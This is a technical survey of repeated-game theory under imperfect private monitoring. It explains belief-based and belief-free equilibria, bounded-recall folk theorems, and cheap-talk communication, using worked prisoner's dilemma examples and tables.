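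Bounded recall can limit cooperation in other settings. Cole and Kocherlakota (2005) studied versions of the prisoner's dilemma with noisy public signals, considering only equilibria in which both players always do the same thing after the same signals. *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall under (Almost) Perfect Monitoring* (Mailath and Olszewski, 2008) reports that bounded recall reduces the available payoffs in some of these games to a single point, while unlimited recall allows more. That point must be the payoff from mutual defection, since permanent defection is always an equilibrium and needs no memory.

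In *How Robust is the Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Monitoring?*, Hörner and Olszewski (2006) argue that this loss comes from the symmetry requirement, from signals that reveal too little about who did what, or from both. They prove a folk theorem with bounded recall for public monitoring and extend it to almost-public monitoring without requiring the signals to be nearly perfect. Their players alternate between ordinary play and communication phases, in which their actions encode how play should continue, so they can then forget what happened before.

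The theorem requires a random draw that everyone can see, and the players must sometimes be exactly indifferent between actions. There must also be at least as many public signals as combinations of actions. Two players with two actions each need four signals, so the theorem does not cover the project, which has only success and failure. The memory is bounded only for a given discount factor. In Hörner and Olszewski's proof, its length grows without limit as the players become more patient.

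### A flawed proof and its repair

*Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring* (Mailath and Morris, 2002) claimed a folk theorem for signals that are both almost public and almost perfect. Mailath and Morris believed that the strategies in their proof had bounded recall, but acknowledged in 2006 that this was false. Mailath and Olszewski call the proof "fundamentally flawed".

A prisoner's dilemma shows why bounded recall is hard to achieve. Players A and B take turns defecting while the other cooperates, and a deviation should lead to two rounds of mutual defection. Suppose the players see every action correctly but remember only the last three rounds.

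| Round | What the rule prescribes | A does | B does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A cooperates, B defects | cooperates | defects |
| 2 | A defects, B cooperates | defects | cooperates |
| 3 | A cooperates, B defects | defects | defects |
| 4 | both defect | cooperates | defects |
| 5 | both defect | defects | cooperates |
| 6 | A cooperates, B defects | cooperates | defects |

A deviates in round 3 and should face punishment in rounds 4 and 5. Instead, A cooperates in round 4 as if the cycle had resumed. B would rather restore the cycle than continue the punishment, so B goes back to it in round 5. By round 6, the last three rounds look like a normal return to the cycle after a completed punishment. A has escaped punishment, so the threat does not deter the original deviation.

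Mailath and Olszewski solve this by fixing certain rounds in advance as announcement rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, if both players cooperate in an announcement round, they play the agreed cycle until the next one. Otherwise, they defect until the next one. Players who have seen a deviation also defect in the next announcement round, which renews the punishment. Neither player can cancel it alone, because the other is still defecting. The punishment can last forever, as under grim trigger, but the players only have to remember what happened since the last announcement round.

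For three or more players, the strategies use a longer announcement phase, in which the players' actions serve as yes-or-no votes on who, if anyone, the group should punish. This gives a folk theorem with bounded recall under perfect monitoring, and the result still holds when signals are private but almost perfect and almost public. The signals do not have to become more accurate as the players become more patient.

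### Given strategies and all possible equilibria

Mailath and Morris take an equilibrium of the public game and ask whether its strategies still form an equilibrium when signals become slightly private. If grim trigger fails, some other strategy may still achieve the same payoffs, and they state that their results do not determine the full set of payoffs that equilibria can achieve. They defend the narrower question partly because economists who study real cases usually test specific strategies.

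Their positive and negative results also apply only to strict equilibria, not to those that depend on players being indifferent between actions. They note that players who randomise can sometimes approximate trigger strategies even under private monitoring.

The positive result also depends on the number of signals being finite. Pęski (2012), in *An anti-folk theorem for finite past equilibria in repeated games*, considers infinitely many signals about the other players, varying continuously, for example, from clearly good to clearly bad. A strategy that distinguishes only finitely many kinds of history must then treat some signals differently even though they lead to almost the same beliefs. Pęski also adds small random changes to each player's payoffs, which rule out equilibria that depend on exact indifference. He proves that under these conditions the players play an equilibrium of the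 one-round game in every round, so in the prisoner's dilemma they always defect. Such signals can be arbitrarily close to public in the sense that players nearly always see the same thing, but after a few rare signals a player can no longer be confident about what the others saw.

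## Equilibria that restore cooperation without communication

Matsushima's theorem need not hold when players randomise, and game theorists have used this to sustain cooperation in two ways. In a belief-based equilibrium, players randomise at the start of the game, so a bad signal is evidence about which strategy the other chose. They then act on their beliefs about each other. In a belief-free equilibrium, players randomise throughout, with probabilities that keep the other player indifferent, so no one's best choice depends on their beliefs.

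### Making a bad signal informative

Sekiguchi (1997) constructed the first equilibrium with nearly full cooperation under private monitoring, in *Efficiency in repeated prisoner's dilemma with private monitoring*. Before round 1, each player privately picks grim trigger or permanent defection at random, then sticks to it.

Suppose B picks grim trigger with probability 0.9. A cooperates in round 1 and gets a bad signal. Either B cooperated and the signal is false, which has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, or B defected and the signal is correct, which has probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. A now thinks there is only a 50% chance that B cooperated. If B were certain to start with grim trigger, A would dismiss the signal as an error. The chance that B will cooperate in round 2 is only 45%, because B may have got a false signal about A.

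From round 2 on, a bad signal is informative even if the players don't randomise again. Suppose A has seen only cooperation for many rounds and then gets a bad signal. Sekiguchi compares two explanations. A's new signal may be false, or B may have got a false signal one round earlier and started to defect. Each explanation involves one error, so they are equally likely. In every other case that fits A's history, B has also stopped cooperating. A must therefore think it at least 50% likely that B has stopped.

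Obara (1999) points out in *The Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Private Monitoring* that this reasoning still depends on the players randomising before round 1. If both players were certain to start with grim trigger, neither would react to a bad signal in round 1. A bad signal in round 2 then could not result from such a reaction, so the players would ignore it too, and so on.

### Why patient players have to split the game

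In the running example, a confidence of 45% is still too high for A to punish. The table shows A's expected total payoff from each strategy at a discount factor of 0.9.

| | B is on grim trigger | B is defecting forever |
|---|---|---|
| A plays grim trigger | 4.02 | −0.39 |
| A defects forever | 1.49 | 0 |

Cooperating gains A 2.53 if B is still cooperating and loses 0.39 if B is not. It is therefore worthwhile whenever A thinks the chance that B is still cooperating is above 0.39/(2.53 + 0.39), or about 13%. In general, this threshold is

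g(1 − (1 − ε)²δ) / ((1 − 2ε)δ),

which falls as δ rises. Patient players have so much to gain from a continuing relationship that they will risk cooperating with a partner who has probably stopped. But if they don't punish, the threat that was supposed to deter defection disappears. Aoyagi and colleagues note that their discount factor of 0.9 is too high for this reason.

The solution, which economists call Ellison's trick after Glenn Ellison, is to make the players artificially less patient by having them treat the game as several separate games played in turn. With nine games, the first uses rounds 1, 10, 19 and so on, the second uses rounds 2, 11, 20 and so on, and what happens in one doesn't affect the others. The next round of the same game is nine rounds away, so the discount factor within each game is 0.9 to the ninth power, or about 0.39. A now gains only 0.10 by cooperating with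 a cooperative partner but still loses 0.37 by cooperating with a defector, so the threshold rises to 79%.

The threshold has to lie between 42% and about 89%. After a long run of good signals followed by a bad one, A thinks there is a 42% chance that B is still cooperating, so if the threshold is lower than that, A will ignore the bad signal. After an unbroken run of good signals, A's confidence settles at about 89%, because B may always have just received a false signal. If the threshold is higher than that, A will eventually stop cooperating even though it has seen only good signals.

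| Number of separate games | Discount factor within each | Threshold | Is it an equilibrium? | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 13% | no, players ignore bad signals | – |
| 5 | 0.59 | 39% | no, players ignore some bad signals | – |
| 6 | 0.53 | 48% | yes | 0.32 |
| 9 | 0.39 | 79% | yes | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 92% | no, players stop cooperating after good signals | – |

The threshold is also the probability with which each player must pick grim trigger at the start, because the other player is willing to pick either strategy only at that probability. The starting probability of 0.9 used above is therefore slightly too high for an equilibrium. With nine games, each player starts on grim trigger 79% of the time.

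If both players can see the same random draw, they can use it to restart the game instead of splitting it. With a 60% chance of a restart after each round, they start each new game by playing grim trigger with probability 88%, and the average payoff is 0.79.

Splitting or restarting the game is necessary. In *On failing to cooperate when monitoring is private*, Compte (2002) studies strategies in which a player who starts to defect never cooperates again. He proves that any equilibrium in such strategies gives sufficiently patient players barely more than the worst payoff they can impose on each other. In a split game, a false signal ends cooperation in only one part.

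### What belief-based equilibria can achieve

In *Belief-Based Equilibria in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Private Monitoring*, Bhaskar and Obara (2000) removed a restriction on payoffs from Sekiguchi's original proof. They showed that in any prisoner's dilemma, patient players can get an average payoff arbitrarily close to that of full cooperation if their signals are accurate enough. If the players also observe a public random draw, the discount factor only needs to be above g/(1 + g), the same condition as for grim trigger under perfect monitoring.

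They also prove a folk theorem for some prisoner's dilemmas, which requires equilibria that favour one player. To favour A, the game starts with a phase in which A defects and B almost always cooperates. A public draw decides when this phase ends. A then plays grim trigger if its last signal about B was good and defects forever if it was bad. This gives B a reason to cooperate while A defects.

Adding players can make it easier to start a punishment. Suppose there are three players, and player 1 sees player 2 defect after a long run of cooperation. The signal may be false, or player 2 may be punishing because of a false signal about player 1 or player 3 in the previous round. If these three errors are equally likely, as Obara assumes, the chance that somebody has stopped cooperating is at least two thirds. With n players, it is at least (n − 1)/n. Once one player defects, the others soon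 follow, so player 1 has little to gain by waiting.

Players don't need to randomise if their errors coincide a little more often than chance. Suppose both signals are false in 3% of rounds, instead of 1% as in the running example, while each signal is still wrong 10% of the time. A player who gets a bad signal in round 1 is certain that its partner cooperated, but thinks there is a 30% chance that the partner also got a bad signal. With a 60% chance of a restart after each round, that 30% chance is enough to make punishment worthwhile. Both players can start on grim trigger with certainty, and their average payoff is about 0.94.

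Under Bhaskar and Obara's general condition, the players would have to err together in just over 1.1% of rounds. A correlation this small works only if the effective discount factor is almost exactly right. Bhaskar and van Damme's fruit traders needed to err together much more often because they had only two seasons and could not adjust their patience. The condition always fails when signals are independent.

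### Making the other player indifferent

Piccione (2002), in *The Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, and Ely and Välimäki (1999), in *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma*, construct equilibria in which neither player needs to work out what the other has seen. Ely, Hörner and Olszewski (2004), in *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games*, call an equilibrium belief-free if each player's strategy remains optimal whatever the other's private history is, so a player who saw that history would have no reason to change its plan.

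In a simple form of Ely and Välimäki's version, each player remembers only the latest signal. B cooperates with probability p after a good signal about A and with probability q after a bad one. The difference p − q is B's retaliation intensity. W₊ is A's average payoff from this round on if B's last signal about A was good, and W₋ is that payoff if the signal was bad. A does not know which of the two applies. The derivation, which follows Aoyagi and colleagues, has four steps.

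1. A must be indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Defecting gains g in this round, which has a weight of 1 − δ in the average. Cooperating raises the probability that B gets a good signal from ε to 1 − ε, an increase of 1 − 2ε. So

(1 − δ)g = δ(1 − 2ε)(W₊ − W₋).

2. Since A is indifferent, its payoff can be worked out as if it defects in this round. It then gets 1 + g if B cooperates and 0 if B defects, and B's next signal is good with probability ε. So

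W₊ = (1 − δ)p(1 + g) + δ[εW₊ + (1 − ε)W₋]

W₋ = (1 − δ)q(1 + g) + δ[εW₊ + (1 − ε)W₋].

3. The terms in square brackets are the same in both lines, so they cancel when the second line is subtracted from the first:

W₊ − W₋ = (1 − δ)(p − q)(1 + g).

4. Putting this into the equation from step 1 and dividing both sides by 1 − δ gives

p − q = g / (δ(1 − 2ε)(1 + g)).

In the running example, this is 0.357/(0.9 × 0.8 × 1.357), or about 0.37. By cooperating, A gives up 0.357 now but raises the probability that B gets a good signal by 0.8. A good signal raises the probability that B cooperates in the next round by 0.37, and B's cooperation is worth 1.357 to A. With a weight of 0.9 on the next round, A's expected gain is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.37 × 1.357, or about 0.357. This equals what A gives up, so A is indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

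B is indifferent only if A punishes some bad signals and forgives others, and A is willing to do this only if B retaliates with an intensity of 0.37. If B retaliated more, A would do best to cooperate in every round and ignore its own signals. Tit-for-tat, with an intensity of 1, has this effect, and so does the generous tit-for-tat that punishes two thirds of bad signals. If B retaliated less, A would do best to defect in every round.

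The formula sets only the difference between p and q. The players do best with p = 1 and q = 0.63, which means that they always cooperate after a good signal and forgive a bad one 63% of the time. If both start by cooperating, each cooperates in about 95% of rounds in the long run. The average payoff is

1 − εg / (1 − 2ε),

or about 0.955. This is more than the 0.91 that tolerant grim trigger gave with public signals, and the players need neither a common record nor a random draw that both can see.

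### Why noisier signals require more retaliation

As the error rate rises, the players have to react more strongly to each bad signal.

| Error rate | Retaliation intensity needed | Best average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| 20% | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 35% | 0.97 | 0.58 |

Players in this equilibrium punish bad signals at a rate that makes the other player indifferent between cooperating and defecting, not because they believe the signals. At an error rate of 10%, about two thirds of the bad signals they get are false. When signals are noisier, defecting raises the chance of a bad signal by less, so players must punish bad signals at a higher rate to maintain the same deterrent. Above an error rate of about 35%, the required punishment rate would be more than 1, so no equilibrium of this form exists.

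A belief-based equilibrium has no such rule, because players respond to what they infer from a signal. The two approaches therefore lead to different predictions about behaviour, which experimenters have tested in the laboratory.

Aoyagi and colleagues point out that the same strategies are an equilibrium when signals are public, because a player who is indifferent whatever signal the other has seen remains indifferent after learning it. The strategies are also an equilibrium under perfect monitoring if the error rate in the formula is set to zero.

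### Extending the folk theorem

Ely and Välimäki prove a folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma with sufficiently accurate private signals, which can be independent. Their strategies need only finitely many internal states, while Obara notes that Piccione's need infinitely many.

Some of these equilibria give the players very unequal payoffs. Because each player is always indifferent, its payoff depends only on the other player's strategy. Ely and colleagues show that one player's strategy from one belief-free equilibrium therefore forms an equilibrium with the other player's strategy from another, provided that the same actions are optimal at each date in both original equilibria. In the running example, B could use the generous strategy above while A starts by defecting, always defects after a bad signal and cooperates 37% of the time after a good one. In this equilibrium, A gets 0.955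 a round and B gets about 0.045.

Ely and colleagues also found that, as the noise vanishes, belief-free equilibria reach all the payoffs in the folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma, but not for most other games. The best average payoff in the table does not depend on the discount factor, so players who use only the latest signal cannot make up for poor signals by being more patient.

In 2004, Hitoshi Matsushima, whose earlier theorem had ruled out cooperation in pure strategies, overcame the noise limit for the prisoner's dilemma. His folk theorem requires conditionally independent signals, but they need to be only slightly informative. As Ely and colleagues describe it, he added a review phase to Ely and Välimäki's strategies, in which players collect signals over many rounds before deciding whether to punish. Suppose a review lasts 100 rounds, with one signal in ten wrong. A player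 who always cooperates causes about 10 bad signals, and has less than one chance in a thousand of causing more than 20. A player who always defects causes about 90. False punishments are therefore rare, but the rule must also deter a player from defecting just a few times.

Independence matters here because a player must not find out during a review whether it is likely to pass. If signals were correlated, A might infer from its own signals that B had already seen too many bad ones for A to pass. A would then have no reason to go on cooperating. Long reviews also require very patient players, because at a discount factor of 0.9, a punishment 100 rounds away has almost no weight.

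*The Folk Theorem for Games with Private Almost-Perfect Monitoring* (Hörner and Olszewski, 2006) covers games with any finite number of players and actions. It assumes almost perfect signals and the full-dimensionality condition that Fudenberg and Maskin used. In its equilibria, players are indifferent between certain plans at the start of each block of rounds, but have ordinary incentives within the block.

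Sugaya (2011), in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, proved a folk theorem for any number of players and for nearly all ways in which signals might depend on actions, provided that each player has enough different signals. The signals need not be almost perfect, almost public or independent, and the players need neither communication nor a public random draw. Sugaya calculated the worst payoff that the others can impose on a player without letting them randomise, so in some games the theorem covers fewer payoffs than the usual folk theorem.

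These theorems require players to be patient enough, and the patience required depends on the signals. *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) derives a bound on how strong the players' incentives can be, based on the discount factor, how precisely the signals reveal deviations, and how much payoffs vary during equilibrium play. The bound applies to both public and private monitoring. If signals become less precise and the players do not become correspondingly more patient, cooperation eventually becomes impossible, whatever strategies they use.

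### Checking strategies by computer

Checking whether a strategy is an equilibrium is usually hard, because a player's beliefs can depend on everything it has seen. The check is easier for finite automata, which are strategies with a fixed number of internal states, such as "cooperating" and "punishing", and rules for moving between them. If B uses an automaton, A only has to keep track of how likely B is to be in each state.

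A's task is then a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of a single decision-maker with noisy information about a hidden state. In *Automated Equilibrium Analysis of Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, Joe, Iwasaki and colleagues use existing POMDP software to check whether an automaton is a best reply to itself. Researchers can then look for simple equilibria directly instead of constructing complicated ones to prove a theorem. In *Achieving Sustainable Cooperation in Generalized Prisoner's Dilemma with Observation Errors*, Shigenaka, Yamamoto and colleagues observe that earlier studies had found cooperation to be sustainable only in ideal situations. They examine strategies that punish for a single round.

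### Would players follow these strategies?

Wolitzky's doubts about indifferent players apply especially to belief-free equilibria. If A and B both use the generous strategy above, each gets 0.955. If A instead defects in every round while B keeps using that strategy, A still gets 0.955, but B's payoff falls to about −0.25. The equilibrium relies on A not exploiting B, even though A would lose nothing by doing so.

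Game theorists have a general reply to worries of this kind, which goes back to John Harsanyi (1973). Each player may have small private reasons to prefer one action or the other. Because these reasons vary from occasion to occasion, the player's choices look random from outside, even though no one needs to toss a coin. Explaining a mixed strategy in this way is called purification.

Belief-based equilibria are easy to purify. A player who happens to be strongly tempted in round 1 starts by defecting, and others start on grim trigger. After that, each player strictly prefers what the strategy prescribes, so small changes in payoffs don't affect play. Obara also suggests imagining a population in which most people always use grim trigger and a few always defect.

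The same reply works less well for belief-free equilibria. Suppose A's gain from defecting varies slightly from round to round. A strictly prefers to defect when the gain is slightly above 0.357 and to cooperate when it is slightly below. Either way, A's choice no longer depends on its last signal about B, and that dependence was B's only reason to cooperate.

*Purification in the Infinitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris, 2004) examines this problem under perfect monitoring. They found that strategies with a memory of one round generally cannot be purified by others of the same kind, but can be if players can remember the whole game. So the objection does not rule out belief-free play altogether, but the purified strategies lose much of the simplicity that made it attractive. If memory is limited, cooperation may not survive such shocks at all, as in Pęski's theorem.

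The economist Yuval Heller objected to belief-free equilibria on evolutionary grounds. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once almost everyone uses it, any rare alternative does worse. Heller showed that belief-free equilibria are not robust to small changes in how potential opponents behave, and that they are extremely unstable in games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

The running example shows why. Suppose nearly everyone uses the generous strategy and a few people always defect. Both get 0.955 against users of the strategy. Against someone who always defects, a user gets −0.25 while another defector gets 0. So the defectors do better overall, however rare they are, and their numbers grow.

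Obara's population has a similar weakness. In the version with nine separate games, grim trigger and permanent defection do equally well when 21% of people defect. If the share rises above that, defection does better and spreads. If it falls below, grim trigger does better and the defectors die out. Once they are gone, a bad signal in round 1 is no longer informative.

### Equilibria that do not depend on the exact discount factor

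Cavounidis and colleagues call strategies that remain an equilibrium at every sufficiently high discount factor a Blackwell equilibrium, after David Blackwell, who proposed a similar criterion in 1962 for problems with a single decision-maker. They argue that people often know only vaguely how long an interaction will last. A player may also represent a group, such as a firm or a country, whose members differ in patience.

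The generous strategy, with its retaliation intensity of 0.3655, fails this test. At a discount factor of 0.91, the required intensity is 0.3615, so B retaliates slightly too much and A should always cooperate. At 0.89, it is 0.3696, so B retaliates slightly too little and A should always defect. But a player who follows the strategy anyway loses only about 0.004 each time it takes the wrong action, so the strategy remains very close to an equilibrium.

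No adjustment can restore cooperation when signals are independent, because permanent defection is then the only possible outcome. Cavounidis and colleagues' proof starts from the first round in which a player either randomises or responds to an earlier signal. Before that round, everyone's actions are predictable, so a player's signals carry no information about what the other has seen. The player must therefore be indifferent between at least two plans at every discount factor above the required level.

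The difference in payoff between two plans is a sum of the form d₀ + d₁δ + d₂δ² + …, where δ is the discount factor and d₀ is the difference in the current round. This sum can be zero over a whole range of discount factors only if every coefficient is zero, including d₀. Cooperating and defecting would then have to give the same payoff in the current round, but in the prisoner's dilemma defecting always gives g more.

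This is a special feature of games like the prisoner's dilemma. Cavounidis and colleagues give a counterexample in which two players choose between "hawk" and "dove". Two doves get 4 each, two hawks get 0, and a hawk facing a dove gets 5 while the dove gets 1. If the other player chooses hawk half the time, both actions give an average of 2.5 in that round, so a player can be indifferent at any discount factor. In their equilibrium, both players choose dove in odd rounds. In even rounds, a player chooses hawk after seeing a hawk, and with probability 4/9 after seeing a dove. If one signal in ten is wrong, each player chooses hawk in exactly half of the even rounds. A player who chooses hawk in an odd round gains 1 but then faces a hawk about 94% of the time in the next round. This deters deviations at every discount factor above 18/23, or about 0.78.

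The result also depends on independent signals. In the earlier example where both players err together in 3% of rounds, they could use grim trigger without randomising, restarting with a 60% probability after each round. They would need a random draw that both can see to decide when to restart. Neither player gains by deviating at any discount factor above 0.87, so they do not have to know how patient the other is.

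## Theory of cooperation when players report what they saw

Belief-based and belief-free equilibria are complicated or fragile because the players have no common record of what happened. Players can create one by talking to each other. In the standard model, the players choose their actions, each gets a private signal, and then they all simultaneously announce what they saw. The signals stay private and may be wrong, but everyone hears the same announcements. If the players base their actions only on past announcements, they always agree on whether they are cooperating or punishing, just as they would with public signals.

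Compte's *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (1998) and Kandori and Matsushima's *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion* (1998) used this idea to prove folk theorems. The announcements are "cheap talk", meaning they don't directly affect payoffs and nobody can verify them, so the hard part is giving players a reason to tell the truth.

### Why a player might lie

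Suppose A and B cooperate until someone reports a bad signal, and then defect forever. Aoyagi (2005), in *Collusion through mediated communication in repeated games with imperfect private monitoring*, explains that this strategy fails for the same reason as grim trigger without communication. When A sees a bad signal, A assumes it is an error and reports a good one to keep cooperation going, so B can defect without being punished.

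Fines create the opposite temptation. If each player had to pay the other 0.5 after a bad signal about itself, as in the earlier example with public signals, A would claim to have seen a bad signal every round to collect the money. Players may also lie to end a punishment. If it lasts until both report good signals, both will report them immediately.

Aoyagi points out that players report honestly only if their future payoffs either do not depend on their own reports or also depend on the others' reports.

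### Reports that affect only other players

With three players, each player's payoff can be made independent of its own report. Suppose C joins A and B, each gets 1 if all three cooperate, and defecting still gains a player 0.357. One signal in ten is wrong. The players agree on the following fines.

| Who reports | About whom | Who pays 0.5 if the report is bad | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
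| C | A | A | B |
| A | B | B | C |
| B | C | C | A |

As with public signals, a fine of 0.5 is enough to deter defection, and false signals do not lower the group's total payoff. A's report only determines whether B pays C, so A cannot profit from lying. Everyone hears the reports and knows who owes what, so the players can still punish anyone who refuses to pay.

Obara (2005), in *Folk Theorem with Communication*, describes how both 1998 papers use transfers like these, in which the other players' reports determine what one player gives another. The transfers need not be money, because the players can instead change how they play in later rounds so that one gains and another loses.

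As in the folk theorem for public signals, the players must also be able to tell who deviated. If C saw only the combined output of A and B, C could not tell from a poor result which of them to punish. Kandori and Matsushima therefore assume that the remaining players' signals can statistically distinguish a deviation by one player from a deviation by another.

*On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) applies this theorem to firms that agree to tell each other about security breaches. A firm cannot verify that the others have disclosed everything, but it can report its suspicions on a shared platform. If the firms are patient enough, these reports can sustain full disclosure, even though each firm would rather hide its own breaches.

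Another method has two players watch the same person and punishes both watchers if their reports conflict. Elchanan Ben-Porath and Michael Kahneman used it in a model where the watchers see every action correctly. Aoyagi shows that it fails when signals are noisy. Suppose B and C watch A, and B gets a bad signal. B still thinks that A cooperated and that C probably got a good signal, so B reports a good signal to avoid a conflict. C would do the same after a bad signal, so A can defect without being punished.

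### Why two players find it harder

With two players, there is nobody else to receive the fine. If A's report must not affect A's own payoff, neither player can receive what B loses because of it. In the running example, B must lose about 0.45 after each bad report, because defecting raises the chance of one by 0.8 and gains B 0.357. One report in ten is a false alarm, so each player loses about 0.045 a round and gets an average of 0.955. The generous belief-free equilibrium gives the same average, so reporting after every round does not raise the players' payoffs.

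Compte showed that players can reduce this waste by delaying their reports. The idea comes from Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce's work on public signals. If the players report only at the end of a block of rounds, and B is punished only if every signal about B in that block was bad, a single defection by B makes punishment nine times as likely. The table ignores discounting within the block.

| Rounds in a block | Chance of a false punishment | Loss needed to deter one defection | Average cost per round |
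|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.45 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 1% | 4.5 | 0.022 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 45 | 0.015 |

The expected loss is the same for a block of any length, so longer blocks have a smaller loss per round. But they need much larger punishments. At a discount factor of 0.9, all future cooperation is worth only 9, so no punishment can take away 45. A block of three rounds would need a discount factor of about 0.98.

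A must also keep its signals secret until the block ends. If B learned after the first round that A had received a good signal, B would know that it could no longer be punished and would defect for the rest of the block. Correlated signals cause the same problem here as in Matsushima's long reviews. Compte therefore assumed that signals are independent when players follow the equilibrium. He found that two players can almost always get close to an efficient outcome, but he proved a folk theorem only for three or more players.

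Obara extended the method to two players with correlated signals by making each player's punishment depend on both players' reports. An honest cooperator has the same chance of a bad mark whatever signal it gets, so it learns nothing during the block about whether it will be punished. Defecting or lying raises that chance, because a false report tends to fit poorly with the other player's. This works only if a player's signals are informative enough about what the other saw.

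In Aoyagi's solution, a mediator secretly tells each player what to do, occasionally telling one to defect, and then collects their reports. Punishment starts if either player's report about the other does not match what the mediator told the other to do. In the running example, where signals are wrong 10% of the time, suppose the mediator tells B to defect in 20% of rounds. When A gets a bad signal, there is a 69% chance that B was told to defect, so A does best to report what it saw. Honest reporting is A's best choice as long as the mediator tells B to defect in more than 10% of rounds, which is the error rate. Aoyagi's folk theorem assumes that the signals about each player, taken together, are almost perfect, so instructions to defect can be rare.

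### Strict reasons to be honest

In the three-player example, A does equally well whether it lies or tells the truth, so a small bribe from B, or a slight disadvantage to reporting accurately, could change what A says.

McLean and colleagues look for equilibria without this weakness. They require that any deviation in actions or reports reduce the player's payoff by at least some fixed amount, whatever messages the players have sent before, unless the deviation has no effect. Each player's future can depend on everyone's reports, including the player's own. They prove a folk theorem under conditions similar to Kandori and Matsushima's, but with weaker requirements on the signals.

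Strict incentives rule out randomising and limit how harshly the players can punish, because a player under punishment must strictly prefer its prescribed action to any other. This is easy to arrange in the prisoner's dilemma, where a player facing permanent defection does best to defect too. In other games, the worst punishment may leave the player indifferent, so the others must use a milder one.

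Players cannot have a strict incentive to report honestly if their signals are independent, because the argument behind Matsushima's anti-folk theorem applies to messages as well as actions. A player can have a strict incentive only if its signal helps it predict what the others will report.

### Checking reports against each other

Awaya and Krishna (2019), in *Communication and cooperation in repeated games*, give an example in which correlated signals make cooperation possible, but only if the players talk. Two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. Each player sees a red or blue signal. If both cooperate, they nearly always see the same colour. If either defects, each player is equally likely to see red or blue, independently of what the other sees.

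For instance, the players might be researching a question with two equally likely answers. A player who does the work nearly always finds the right answer, while a player who skips it guesses. If both work, their answers usually match.

Each player sees red half the time whatever anyone does, so a signal on its own contains no information about the other's action. Without communication, defecting does not change what the other player does later. Both players therefore always defect, however patient they are.

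Now suppose the players announce their colours after each round, cooperate as long as the announcements have always matched, and defect forever after any mismatch. Suppose also that when both cooperate, their colours differ 1% of the time. A cooperator who lies about its colour raises the chance of a mismatch from 1% to 99%. A player who defects faces a 50% chance of a mismatch whatever it reports, because it can only guess what the other saw. At a discount factor of 0.9, honest cooperation gives each player an average of about 1.83, while defecting once gives about 1.13.

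For talking to help, the signals have to agree more when the players cooperate. In another of Awaya and Krishna's examples, the signals agree when both players defect and are independent otherwise. A player can then defect and announce a random colour, and its reports look exactly like those of an honest cooperator, so talking does not help and both players always defect.

In these examples, actions do not affect the signals that each player gets on its own. Awaya and Krishna also derive a limit on cooperation without communication when they affect them slightly. Let η be the most that one player's deviation can change the probability of any event in the other players' signals. Without communication, no equilibrium can produce average play from which a player could gain more than

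2Mηδ² / (1 − δ)

per round by always choosing one fixed action while the others' average play stayed the same. Here M is the largest payoff in the game, ignoring signs. In the red and blue example, M is 3 and defecting always gains a player 1. If η is 0.001 and the discount factor is 0.9, each player can cooperate in at most about 5% of rounds, counting later rounds for less. The two players' average payoff is then at most about 0.10, compared with about 1.83 if they talk.

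Sugaya's folk theorem shows that communication is usually unnecessary if players are patient enough. Awaya and Krishna's result is consistent with this because they keep the players' patience fixed and make the signals noisier. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2025) used correlated signals of this kind in a laboratory experiment, although with public monitoring.

### Passing reports through a network

In the models discussed so far, every player hears every report. In *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (Benso, 2025), players see and talk only to their neighbours. They see their neighbours' actions without error, but monitoring is still private because they don't see what anyone else does. Players who aren't neighbours of a defector can learn of the defection only from other players, who may lie about it.

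Benso proves that a folk theorem holds if and only if the network is 2-connected, meaning that it stays connected after any single player is removed. A chain in which A knows B and B knows C is not 2-connected. B could falsely tell C that A had defected, or keep quiet when A really had, and C could not check. Jérôme Renault and Tristan Tomala had already shown in 1998 that the folk theorem can fail in such networks. A ring is 2-connected, and news can reach each player from two directions.

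Players can use the second route to expose lies. Each message includes a random number that only its direct recipients know. A recipient who knows that the message is false sends the number along the other route. A player who hears an accusation from one neighbour and gets the matching number from another knows that the accuser lied. Players believe an accusation only after hearing it repeatedly without such a warning.

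In a ring of ten players, everyone may need up to 120 rounds to learn of a defection. The group then punishes the defector and later rewards those who carried out the punishment. The proof allows only one player to deviate at a time, so it does not cover two neighbours who agree to tell the same lie.

Which networks support a folk theorem depends on what players see. Laclau (2012), in *Communication in Repeated Network Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, studies players who see their own payoffs but not their neighbours' actions. In this setting, a folk theorem holds if and only if no two players have the same neighbours. If two players do, a drop in their neighbours' payoffs may not reveal which of them defected.

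### Costly messages between hostile groups

In *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2025) study messages that lower the sender's payoff. In each period, an old member of one group meets a young member of another, and each chooses peace or conflict. Mutual peace gives both 1 and mutual conflict gives both 0. If only one attacks, the attacker gets between 0 and 1 and the victim suffers a loss. A normal group therefore wants peace if it is confident enough that the other side does too. Some groups are permanently "bad" and always attack, and neither group knows the other's type.

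People live for two periods. All that they remember from their youth is whether the person they met seemed to attack, and this memory is wrong with probability ε. Before acting, the old person can pay a cost k to send a private message of reassurance. The main condition for normal people to use such messages is

k ≤ 1 − μ,

where μ is the probability that someone with an alarming memory gives to the other group being bad. If μ is 40%, the message can cost at most 0.6. The limit makes sense, because the message can bring about peace, which is worth 1, only if the other group is normal.

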